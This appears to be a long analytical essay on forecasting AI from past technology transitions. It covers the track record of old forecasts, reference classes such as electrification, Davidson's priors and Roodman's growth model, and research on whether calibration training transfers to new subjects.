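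This result is compatible with the hindcasts of cost trends, in which fast-improving technologies had the largest errors, because a forecaster can misjudge the price of computing by a factor of three and still be right that businesses will use computers everywhere. Forecasts about computers may also have been easier. Muehlhauser points out that nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely the 100 innovations were, so there is no baseline to show which ones were obvious.

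People can also extend a visible trend too far. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year per year and would be rising by more than a year per year within a decade. Luu puts the actual increase at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it had not been accelerating.

### Vague words and missing probabilities

Mullins's team wrote a small dictionary to grade vague forecasts consistently. "Soon" meant one to five years, "several" meant four to ten, and "substantial" growth meant more than 30%. The original forecasters may have meant something else. Even with the dictionary, 41% of the verified forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation.

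Graders who know the outcome can easily interpret a vague forecast to fit it. The forecast that Albright's panel rated highest was for cheap, high-capacity communication, both local and worldwide, perhaps using satellites, lasers and "light pipes". A grader in 2002 would naturally think of the internet and optical fibre, but a reader in 1967 might have imagined video telephones. An organiser could measure this effect by adding equally vague invented forecasts without telling the graders. If the graders judged 30% of those correct, a score of 45% for the real ones would be much less impressive.

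Most old forecasts also lack probabilities. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, at even odds give or take a factor of five (17% to 83%). Muehlhauser infers that they put the first 100 above 83%, and so were hugely overconfident. If they had given each one 92%, their Brier score would have been 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% throughout. His judgment may be harsh, since they called the book a framework for speculation and denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Under Mullins's dictionary, "likely" and "will" both count as predictions that the event will happen, so scores based on it don't reflect how confident the forecaster was.

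### Which forecasts survive

According to Open Philanthropy's survey of long-range forecasting, most arguments about whether it works rest on anecdotes. People who think it works cite a few famous successes, and sceptics can cite famous failures.

In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) tried to avoid this by choosing people who were famous for something else. The research group Arb searched the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half of theirs right and Heinlein about 35%. Arb also rated how difficult each prediction was, from something already generally known to something no trend had suggested. These ratings are a sensible substitute for a baseline, and *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* has since applied the scale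 to a recent forecast of AI progress. But the raters knew what had happened, so hindsight bias could have made the correct predictions look easier than they were.

Graders also can't verify every forecast. Mullins's team judged 761 forecasts clear enough to assess but lacked the time or information to verify 326 of them. The true success rate could therefore be anywhere from 20%, if all of those were wrong, to 63%, if all were right. Scoring forecasts also misses the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, because failing to foresee a weapon may hurt an army as much as preparing for the wrong one.

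### Language models as graders

Arb's project took about eight weeks of work, so it would be slow to repeat for many forecasters. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* tested whether language models could do part of the work, using a newspaper article by Asimov. Arb's readers had found 14 predictions in the article. The model found 10 of them and gave 7 of those the same score as Arb had. One model's list varied from 6 to 17 predictions between runs on the same text, so an organiser would need to settle on one list before grading.

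*Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, December 2025) describes a larger project, in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a language model to judge which users of Hacker News, a technology forum, had been prescient ten years earlier. The project, *HN Time Capsule*, covers all 930 discussions from the forum's front pages in December 2015 and cost about $60. Taking every front page in a month largely avoids the problem of remembering only famous predictions, but hindsight can still bias the grades, because the model has information about later events when it interprets and rates each comment. A vintage language model, trained only on text from before the outcomes, could first turn each forecast into a precise question, and a modern one could then look up the answer, but nobody seems to have tried this.

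### Old forecasts as practice material and as a baseline

Published predictions can partly replace the crowd forecasts that exercises on older technologies lack. Kahn and Wiener sorted theirs into three lists: the 100 innovations they thought likely, 25 they thought less likely, and ten radical possibilities they did not expect by 2000, if ever. An organiser could shuffle all 135 and ask a trainee to estimate, as of the end of 1967, the probability that each would happen by 2000. Comparing her answers with the original lists would show whether she separated the likely from the unlikely better than Kahn and Wiener did. Albright's panel graded only the first 100 items, so the organiser would have to grade the other 35.

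She would have an unfair advantage over Kahn and Wiener, though, because she already knows that people don't hibernate. The 81 military forecasts, which Kott and Perconti print in full, are better here because few people know whether any army had stealthy steerable parachutes for delivering supplies by 2020, or mines that soldiers could trigger over a network. The organiser should drop near-certainties, such as the forecast that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield.

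To score the original forecaster on the same scale, the organiser has to convert each unqualified "will" into a probability. If each "will" counts as 70%, Kahn and Wiener's list scores 0.31, which is worse than answering 50% every time. A more demanding baseline would use the rate at which similar forecasts came true in other studies, roughly 35% to 45%.

H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* is an obvious baseline for a trainee placed around 1900, but it appeared in 1901, so the vantage date would have to move to the end of that year. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired government analyst, found about 80% of the book's predictions at least partly right and 60% extremely accurate. Wells expected most people to travel in their own road vehicles, but he mentioned the aeroplane only in a footnote and thought greater New York would grow to 40 million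 people, about twice its actual size a century later. People still read Wells partly because so much of the book came true, so his forecasts are much harder to beat than those of a typical forecaster of the time. The organiser should keep the book out of the evidence packet, or the trainee could match the baseline by copying it.

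## Which past transitions count as comparable

What a trainee comes to expect of AI depends heavily on which past transition the organiser picks. A trainee who practises on electrification learns that a useful technology can take four decades to raise productivity, while one who practises on explosives learns that progress can come suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that the first nuclear weapons increased the energy released per unit of weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Both lessons are true, and AI has something in common with both technologies.

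### The reference class problem

A forty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to both the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners, who die at different rates. She also belongs to the class of smoking marathon runners, but an insurer may have too few records of them to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that people usually treat it as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency within some class. He argues that it also affects the main rival accounts, including versions of the view that a probability is a degree of belief. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The woman then has one chance of death given that she smokes and another given that she runs marathons, and the insurer doesn't need to ask which is the real one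 but still has to decide which to use.

For AI, the choice of comparison can change the starting probability by a factor of more than 10,000. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, considers the objection that this century is unlikely to be the most important one. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. But a 10% chance that humanity starts to settle the galaxy within the next hundred centuries implies a chance of about 1 in 1,000 for this century. The historical record cannot show which of these calculations to start from.

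Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree more about how technological change works than about the technology itself. Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off, but he thinks each successive curve is steeper, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Two people who agree about every past case will therefore disagree about whether AI will plateau if one classes it as a single technology and the other as the next stage of technology in general.

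### Technologies that spread over decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that AI's effects will probably take decades to arrive, not that AI is unimportant. They accept that both earlier technologies transformed society.

Their reasoning depends on separating four stages, which *Lab vs. Life* sets out. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt them, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Each stage needs the one before it, but the early stages also need feedback from the later ones. For example, *Prospect* reports the pair's argument that self-driving cars took longer than expected because they had to learn from rare events, such as a box falling off the lorry ahead, and that hospital systems for predicting sepsis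 often failed once doctors used them on real patients.

A trainee who practises on this class learns to forecast each stage separately. The illustrative forecaster in the electrification exercise needed this habit, since she lost most of her points by expecting the productivity gains too early. But a trainee who sees only transitions that took decades may come to assume that they always take forty years.

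The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it a non sequitur to conclude from AI's gradual arrival that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. It also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The objection is fair, because two technologies can spread at the same speed and have very different effects. Narayanan and Kapoor stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from the technology alone. AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised when they wrote.

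### Adoption and capability are separate checks

In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, a faster uptake than the personal computer's. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that most of these people used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also point out that a personal computer cost far more to try.

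Hours of use are a better measure than number of users for comparing AI with factory motors. A count of users includes people who ask one question a month, just as a count of factories with motors would include those with one small motor. Motors supplied only 0.3% of American factory power about six years after their introduction, so even the lower estimate for AI is ahead of motors at a similar age. The comparison is rough, because working hours and horsepower measure different things and language models existed before ChatGPT, but it suggests that forecasters should not apply the timetable of electrification to AI unchanged. The AI figures are more than two years old, so an assessment of late 2026 would need the current share of working hours.

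Capability figures from late 2026 can't replace evidence from past transitions. Cotra and Denain calculated from OpenAI's published record that the company's pretraining loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. That speedup concerns the invention stage, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delays to come later, so their view is consistent with fast progress in the laboratory and slow change in hospitals.

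Capability could matter more directly if the important changes happened inside the laboratory. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's account with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation. If AI systems can do AI research without years of feedback from use in hospitals and on roads, the history of electricity's adoption is little help in predicting how fast they will improve.

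### Ambitious research goals

A second way to classify AI is as a goal that a scientific field has pursued since 1956. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) uses this class, among others, to estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person at no greater cost, will arrive by 2036. The estimate uses the record of similar projects, the effort so far, and the lack of success by the end of 2020. Davidson deliberately leaves out how good AI systems are.

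Davidson treats each year as a trial. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*m*, then after *N* years of failure the chance in the next year is

1/(*N* + *m*)

Setting *m* to 2 gives Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional formula for someone who knows nothing about the subject. Under this rule, the new field would have had a 91% chance of success within ten years, so Davidson uses past projects to choose a larger *m*.

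To look *k* years ahead, one multiplies together the chances of failing in each year:

(*N* + *m* − 1)/(*N* + *m*) × (*N* + *m*)/(*N* + *m* + 1) × … × (*N* + *m* + *k* − 2)/(*N* + *m* + *k* − 1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

chance of continued failure = (*N* + *m* − 1)/(*N* + *m* + *k* − 1)

Davidson's preferred *m* is about 300. With 64 failures by the end of 2020 and 16 years to go, the chance of continued failure is 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of success by 2036 is 4.2%. The table applies the same formula to his other classes.

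| Comparison class | Chance in the first year | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology a field is trying to build, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 12% |
| The same class, conservative reading | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 1/130 | at most 7.7% |
| Other major technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | at most 1/100 | at most 8.9% |

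The two readings of a single class differ more from each other than the other classes do. Davidson also tried counting growth in researchers or computing power instead of years, which raised the central estimate to 8% or 15%. Open Philanthropy summarises his overall figure as 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

Davidson's data on ambitious technologies consist of 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median makes *m* equal to 76 and gives a new project a 57% chance of success within a century. Davidson knew that the list left out failures, and his conservative estimate is 25%. This is roughly the result of assuming that scientists never reach five of every nine goals. The correction is sensible, but it rests on judgment because nobody had counted the failures.

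A commenter on the forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice. We may call the goal highly ambitious only because 65 years of work have not achieved it, and the formula then lowers the probability again for those same years. Davidson answered that "highly ambitious" would have been an appropriate description in 1956, when people could already see that such a system would automate nearly all labour. Another commenter, on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial". Research isn't a series of independent draws, but Davidson found that models in which researchers must complete several steps in order gave similar answers after a few decades, because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain.

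A more serious limitation is that the formula ignores AI's actual progress. If nobody builds such a system by the end of 2026, the formula gives a 1/370 chance for 2027, compared with 1/364 for 2021. A forecaster who relied on it alone would have lowered their estimate slightly every year since 2020, however much the models improved. This class can still teach a trainee where to start before looking at the details, and that a few decades of failure are weak evidence against a difficult goal.

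### Sudden jumps in performance

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a machine's performance has been rising by 2 units a year, and a new design lifts it from 600 to 800 in five years. At the old rate that gain would have taken 100 years, so the design arrived 95 years early. The group calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

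The researchers examined 38 trends and found substantial jumps in 20 of them and large ones in 15. Twelve trends (32%) had jumps that were both large and robust, all produced by ten events. The researchers found no substantial jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or when the AlexNet program won an image recognition contest in 2012.

AI Impacts (2019) says it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and was looking for jumps, so the 32% is closer to an upper limit on the chance that an ordinary technology will jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* instead starts with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and counts 12 that made a big jump, judging mostly from their Wikipedia articles. A guess that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test brings the estimate to about 8%, which the paper rounds to 10%. Changing how the cases were selected cut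 the estimate by more than two thirds, though the looser judgments may explain some of the difference. The list is also biased, since a technology usually has to matter before anyone puts it in a history of technology.

Whether a transition counts as a jump also depends on the measure used and the trend expected. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence of a jump in energy per dollar. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven jumps if one expects steady or exponential growth, but none if one expects the growth rate itself to rise. One reader of the Wikipedia-based estimate saw GPT-3 as continuous progress because it followed a known scaling law, and another replied that it might still have been a jump in reasoning or in writing code.

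The faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 is not a jump by AI Impacts' definition. The loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November, which equals five and a half years of progress at the earlier rate, so the fall came less than five years early. Many people who follow AI would still call it sudden. Trainees who practise on this class should learn to ask what the measure is before estimating how likely a jump is, and to keep some probability for one even when the trend looks smooth.

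### The growth of the world economy

The widest class treats AI as a possible next step in the whole history of economic growth. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studies estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Output has not grown exponentially over that time, because the growth rate itself has risen as the economy has become larger. In its simplest form, the model is

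growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ

where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output makes the growth rate about 46% higher.

This implies that world output will become infinite around 2060, which is impossible. Output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, so the next doubling should take 13 years, the one after that 9, and so on. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 years. Roodman's full model, which adds random shocks, gives a median date of 2047. He doesn't expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that growth is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Growth might accelerate greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy might collapse.

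Roodman fitted the model to the historical figures, and it seems to fit them very well, since most lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its simulated histories. To test it on figures it had not been fitted to, he also ran a hindcast, fitting the model only to the data before each date and checking where the next figure fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low. If the model were correct, high and low results would be scattered at random. A forecaster using it would have underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and overestimated it in recent decades.

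Earlier forecasts based on accelerating trends have now reached their predicted dates. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from growth in coal output to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated world population growth and found that the population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke. The growth rate they relied on peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

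*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains why growth may have stopped accelerating. If new ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires ever more people to look for them. Growth accelerates only if a richer world also produces more people, and in recent times it has not. Karnofsky thinks the steady growth of the last two centuries could be a blip that would end if technology restored the missing feedback. We can't tell from the output figures whether AI will do this. Roodman also describes a rival model by the economist Robin Hanson, which divides history into a few periods of exponential growth. Hanson suggested that output in the next period might double within days.

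Forecasters can use this class to practice doubting that the recent past is normal. But there has been only one world economy, with perhaps two great accelerations, so the class is poor practice for judging how often acceleration happens.

### What powered flight can test

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) uses a past transition differently, asking how well a common argument about AI would have worked for powered flight. The argument is that transformative AI must be far off because the brain is complex, efficient and poorly understood. People could have said the same of birds, yet engineers built aeroplanes without copying feathers or muscles. Kokotajlo's explanation is that evolution tends to produce complicated and efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work.

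If this is right, the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about how hard AI will be to build. Suppose the probability of a complex brain is 99% if AI is hard to build and 95% if it is easy. Someone who initially gave "hard" a 50% chance should then raise it only to 51%. The conclusion depends on the two probabilities being close, which a critic can dispute. Kokotajlo calls the essay's claims strong opinions, lightly held.

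The history of flight can also be read as evidence that engineers need to understand part of a natural system before they can copy what it does. As *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* points out, the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds. They used simple models of lift, tested them in a wind tunnel, and built gliders before they built an aeroplane. They needed to understand wings, though perhaps not the whole bird. Flight is also only one case, and everyone knows it succeeded. A fair test would include abilities that engineers have tried and failed to copy from nature, but nobody seems to have compiled such a list.

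An organiser could still make the idea into a good exercise by asking trainees to imagine they are in 1900 and to rate arguments as well as give probabilities. Trainees might read an essay on the mysteries of soaring birds, the latest weights of petrol engines and a report on glider accidents, then say how much each should change a forecast. A single case can expose a bad argument this way, even though it isn't enough to estimate a frequency.

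### Leaving out the technologies that disappointed

People chose electricity, the internet and the aeroplane for these comparisons partly because they succeeded, which creates survivorship bias. A trainee who studies only such cases can learn how long successful technologies take to spread, but not how often promising ones succeed. She may therefore overestimate a promising technology's chances.

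Suppose an organiser asks how often a technology that experts considered promising reached half of its expected market within thirty years, and compares three syllabuses. The figures below are invented. The first syllabus has ten famous technologies. The second adds ten that the organiser remembers as disappointments. The third uses all forty that one engineering journal described as promising in a given year, including two obscure successes the organiser had forgotten.

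| Syllabus | Technologies | Successes | Learned frequency | Expected Brier score on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous technologies | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.49 |
| With remembered disappointments | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.21 |
| Everything the journal called promising | 40 | 10 | 25% | 0.19 |

The last column assumes that 25% is the true rate and that the trainee uses the frequency she has learned as her forecast for every new technology. After the first syllabus, she would do about twice as badly as someone who always says 50%. The famous cases were the wrong sample for this question, even though nothing she learned about any single technology was false.

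Adding failures by hand is an improvement, but it makes the learned frequency depend on how many failures the organiser adds. With thirty failures instead of ten, the frequency would have been 20%, and with five it would have been 53%. An organiser who is sceptical about AI will probably remember failures such as airships and supersonic airliners more easily than one who is not.

The organiser also needs to define failure, because a technology may disappoint for fifty years and then succeed, or fail in the market its inventors had in mind and do well in another. If the organiser drops such cases because they are hard to classify, the syllabus will contain only clear successes and failures, and past transitions will seem more predictable to trainees than they were at the time.

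### Choosing cases more carefully

One remedy is to use several reference classes at once. Davidson did this, giving the most weight to ambitious research goals and the least to mathematical conjectures. He chose the weights himself. Reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the moon, of which only the last has been achieved.

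Averaging across classes makes sense only for forecasts of the same thing, not for the date of an invention and the date of an economic boom. Davidson's projects bear on when researchers might build a very capable system, while AI Impacts' trends bear on whether its performance would arrive in a jump. The spread of electricity bears on how soon people would use such a system widely, and Roodman's series bears on how much the economy might then grow. For each question, a trainee can make a separate forecast from each class that applies, then combine them. Once the answers are known, the organiser can score the separate forecasts too, which would show the trainee which kind of comparison she trusts too much.

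An organiser can limit the influence of their own opinions by fixing the rule for choosing cases before looking up any outcomes. The rule might include every invention that received at least three articles in a particular journal between 1895 and 1900, with a vantage date at the end of 1900. The organiser would also write down what counts as success and keep cases whose outcomes are unclear. These steps would stop anyone from adjusting the list to get the answer they wanted, though they would not settle whether inventions of the 1890s resemble AI.

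Matching on causes is more ambitious. The organiser asks what made earlier transitions fast or slow and looks for cases where the same causes were present. Factories electrified slowly partly because the old buildings still worked and their machine tools were designed to run on belts. Most offices already have the computers that AI runs on, so old equipment is a smaller obstacle. Reorganising work around the new tool took a long time in factories and may do so again, and in medicine or driving, safety will slow adoption further. A forecaster who reasons this way may predict different timetables for different industries, which seems more believable than a single date for all.

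Requiring past technologies to share more features with AI excludes those that barely resemble it, but leaves few cases to study. If an organiser starts with 200 technologies and a third of them share any given feature with AI, about 22 will share two features, seven will share three, and two or three will share four.

Hindcasts could help decide which features are worth matching. An analyst could divide the 200 technologies in several ways and see which division best predicted how fast they spread. The analyst might learn that the need for new buildings predicts slow adoption, and that price matters less than expected. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* partly supports this approach, arguing that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. But the most important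 feature of AI may be that it can help design its successors. If none of the 200 technologies shares that feature, no division of them could show how much difference it makes.

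## Would the skill carry over to AI?

Getting good at questions about factory motors helps a forecaster with AI only if part of the skill carries over. Transfer is the effect of practice at one task on performance in another, and it can be negative. For example, a Londoner's habit of looking right before stepping off the kerb is dangerous in Paris, where the nearest traffic comes from the left.

Nobody seems to have measured whether skill at predicting past technology transitions carries over to forecasting AI. Researchers have studied several of the abilities that make up this skill, though, and some transfer better than others.

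| Part of the skill | In the factory exercise | In forecasting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Saying 70% only if such answers prove right 70% of the time | The same |
| Use of base rates | Asking how often promising inventions took half their market in twenty years | Deciding which past cases AI belongs with |
| Reading growth curves | Projecting the motor share from the 1889 and 1899 figures | Projecting benchmark scores or revenue |
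| Judging the lag from invention to effect | Expecting the productivity gains in the 1920s instead of the 1900s | Judging when AI will raise output |
| Knowledge of the technology | Knowing why individual motors needed cheap current | Knowing how laboratories train models and what holds them back |

Calibration should be the easiest part to carry over because it means the same thing in every subject, while knowledge of the details of an older technology, such as shafts and belts, should be the hardest.

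### Calibration improves fast but depends on difficulty

In a classic experiment, *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) put people through 11 sessions. In each session, participants made 200 probability judgments and then received detailed feedback on how well their probabilities had matched the results. They improved a good deal, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training.

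Such quick learning suggests that people learn something simple. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* gives the example of a person who is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% sure, so she decides to say 65% whenever she feels that way. The correction works as long as her success rate for those answers stays at 65%, but the rate may be different on harder questions.

In a follow-up, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the people they had trained, between three months and a year later. They also tested 12 untrained people and eight researchers who knew the literature on overconfidence, including themselves. Everyone answered 500 two-choice questions, such as which of two cities has more people.

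| Group | Correct answers | Overconfidence (percentage points) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | +5.7 | 0.0118 | 0.37 |
| Trained | 68% | −2.9 | 0.0055 | 0.30 |
| Researchers | 75% | −6.8 | 0.0100 | 0.60 |

The trained group was the best calibrated, which is encouraging after so long a gap. The eight researchers knew that people are usually too confident, but they overcorrected and all ended up underconfident.

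The last column compares the drop in each group's confidence from the easy questions to the hard ones with the drop in its accuracy. A score of 1 means that confidence fell as much as accuracy did. The trained group did no better than the untrained one on this measure, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wondered whether the trained group had been lucky to get a test about as hard as its training.

A forecaster moving from factories to AI can't count on that luck. Suppose she practises on historical questions until she is right 70% of the time and 70% confident on average, but is then right on only 55% of AI questions. With a sensitivity of 0.30, her confidence falls by 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 points, to 65.5%. She is now overconfident by 10.5 points, although her practice scores showed no overconfidence. An organiser could mix easy and hard questions and report her calibration on each kind separately,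 but when Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wrote, nobody had managed to make people more sensitive to difficulty.

### Learning about the subject can make people too sure

A forecaster needs discrimination as well as calibration to tell which technologies will succeed. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) found that the two skills need different kinds of teaching. They showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. Then, for 45 minutes, one group of students got personal feedback on their calibration, another heard a lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides.

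| Training | Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | Discrimination, hard slides (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.055 → 0.056 |

Feedback made people less overconfident, mostly because they answered 0% or 100% less often, but it did not help them tell a medieval carving from a classical one. The lecture did, raising the share of correct answers on hard slides from 57% to 71%. On easy slides, however, the students' confidence rose faster than their accuracy. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture presented the distinguishing features of each period as firmer rules than they were.

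An organiser's lecture on why factories electrified slowly should help a trainee judge other factory technologies, but it may also make her overconfident unless she gets feedback on her calibration. It is unlikely to help her tell likely AI outcomes from unlikely ones, just as a lecture on Renaissance painting would not help anyone identify handwriting.

### Moving from general knowledge to a specialism

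The experiment closest to this problem took place at an Australian school of petroleum engineering. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, asked 54 students and recent graduates to answer general-knowledge questions with ranges that they were 80% sure contained the right answer. Some then received a document that explained their results and advised them to widen their ranges. Afterwards, everyone answered more general-knowledge questions and a set on petroleum engineering.

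Before training, the trained group's ranges contained the right answer 42% of the time. Afterwards they did so about 60% of the time for general knowledge and 50% for petroleum, so a little under half of the group's gain carried over to petroleum. But the untrained group also scored about 50% on petroleum, and by that comparison none of the gain carried over. Babadimas and colleagues accept that they can't tell which reading is right. With groups of 25 and 29, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

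They suggest that the students failed to recognise that advice given for general knowledge also applied in their own field. If so, telling them might be enough to fix the problem. The organiser of a technology exercise could do the same, and ask trainees to name an AI question on which they would use each lesson from electrification. Less hopefully, the 31 participants who had already taken a course that taught calibration were no better calibrated than the others.

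The other evidence conflicts. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the more challenging version of the app modestly improved calibration and Brier scores, even though the training was generic and did not cover football. The researchers call this a proof of concept. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two much larger experiments, in which 610 and 871 people judged which of two urban areas had more inhabitants. Feedback did not improve their calibration even on that task, so there was no gain to transfer. The larger samples make this result considerably stronger evidence, though automated feedback is a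 weaker treatment than the personal discussion that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave each participant.

Calibration training can also improve judgments on one kind of question and worsen them on another. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. Before the course, the analysts gave 90% ranges for city populations that were too narrow, and they were underconfident when judging whether one city was larger than another. The course improved their ranges but made them more underconfident on the comparisons. It seems to have lowered their confidence in general without teaching them to recognize when they knew something. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice between the two tests would not easily explain why the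 analysts improved on one task and got worse on the other.

### An hour of training in the Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that general training can carry over comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers to a training module or to none. The module took less than an hour and covered base rates, averaging independent estimates, updating on new evidence, and common biases. Each year the volunteers could choose which of 100 to 150 questions to forecast, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

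Trained forecasters did better than untrained ones in all four tournaments, by between 6% and 12%. In the first, those trained in probability had an average Brier score of 0.38, compared with 0.42 for the untrained, on the older scale that runs to 2. The difference is about 0.02 on the scale used for the factory exercise. The gain is small, but the training took an hour, and the gain held on questions the module had taught nothing specific about.

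In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used. Forecasts marked as using comparison classes, meaning base rates from similar cases, were more accurate than those marked with any other principle. Advice specific to politics, such as knowing the main players and what they want, showed no such link with accuracy. This is consistent with the idea that using base rates is a skill that carries over to other subjects. However, the forecasters chose when to use base rates, and people who think of using them may be better forecasters anyway. There are also fewer obvious base rates for questions about AI than for questions about missile tests.

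Chang and colleagues also found evidence that practice alone may not be enough. Untrained forecasters who returned for a second year did no better than untrained newcomers, and in the third year they did slightly worse (0.36 against 0.33, where lower is better). They had spent months answering real questions and seeing their scores, yet apparently learned little that lasted. Forecasters who revised their answers more often were more accurate, but the researchers did not assign anyone to do this, so diligence could explain the difference.

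The Pastcasting website offers practice but doesn't teach reasoning. The Good Judgment results suggest that a technology exercise should explicitly teach people about base rates. They can't show whether this teaching would help with twenty-year forecasts, because each tournament lasted less than a year.

### Good forecasters facing AI questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers an indirect test of whether forecasting skill gained elsewhere works on AI. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts on particular risks and others superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened on four AI questions.

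| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low, and the superforecasters were further off. If each figure were a single forecast, the experts would have outscored the superforecasters by about 1.04 points per question on the Pastcasting website's logarithmic scale. For comparison, an 80% forecast against a crowd at 60% scores only 0.29 points when the event happens.

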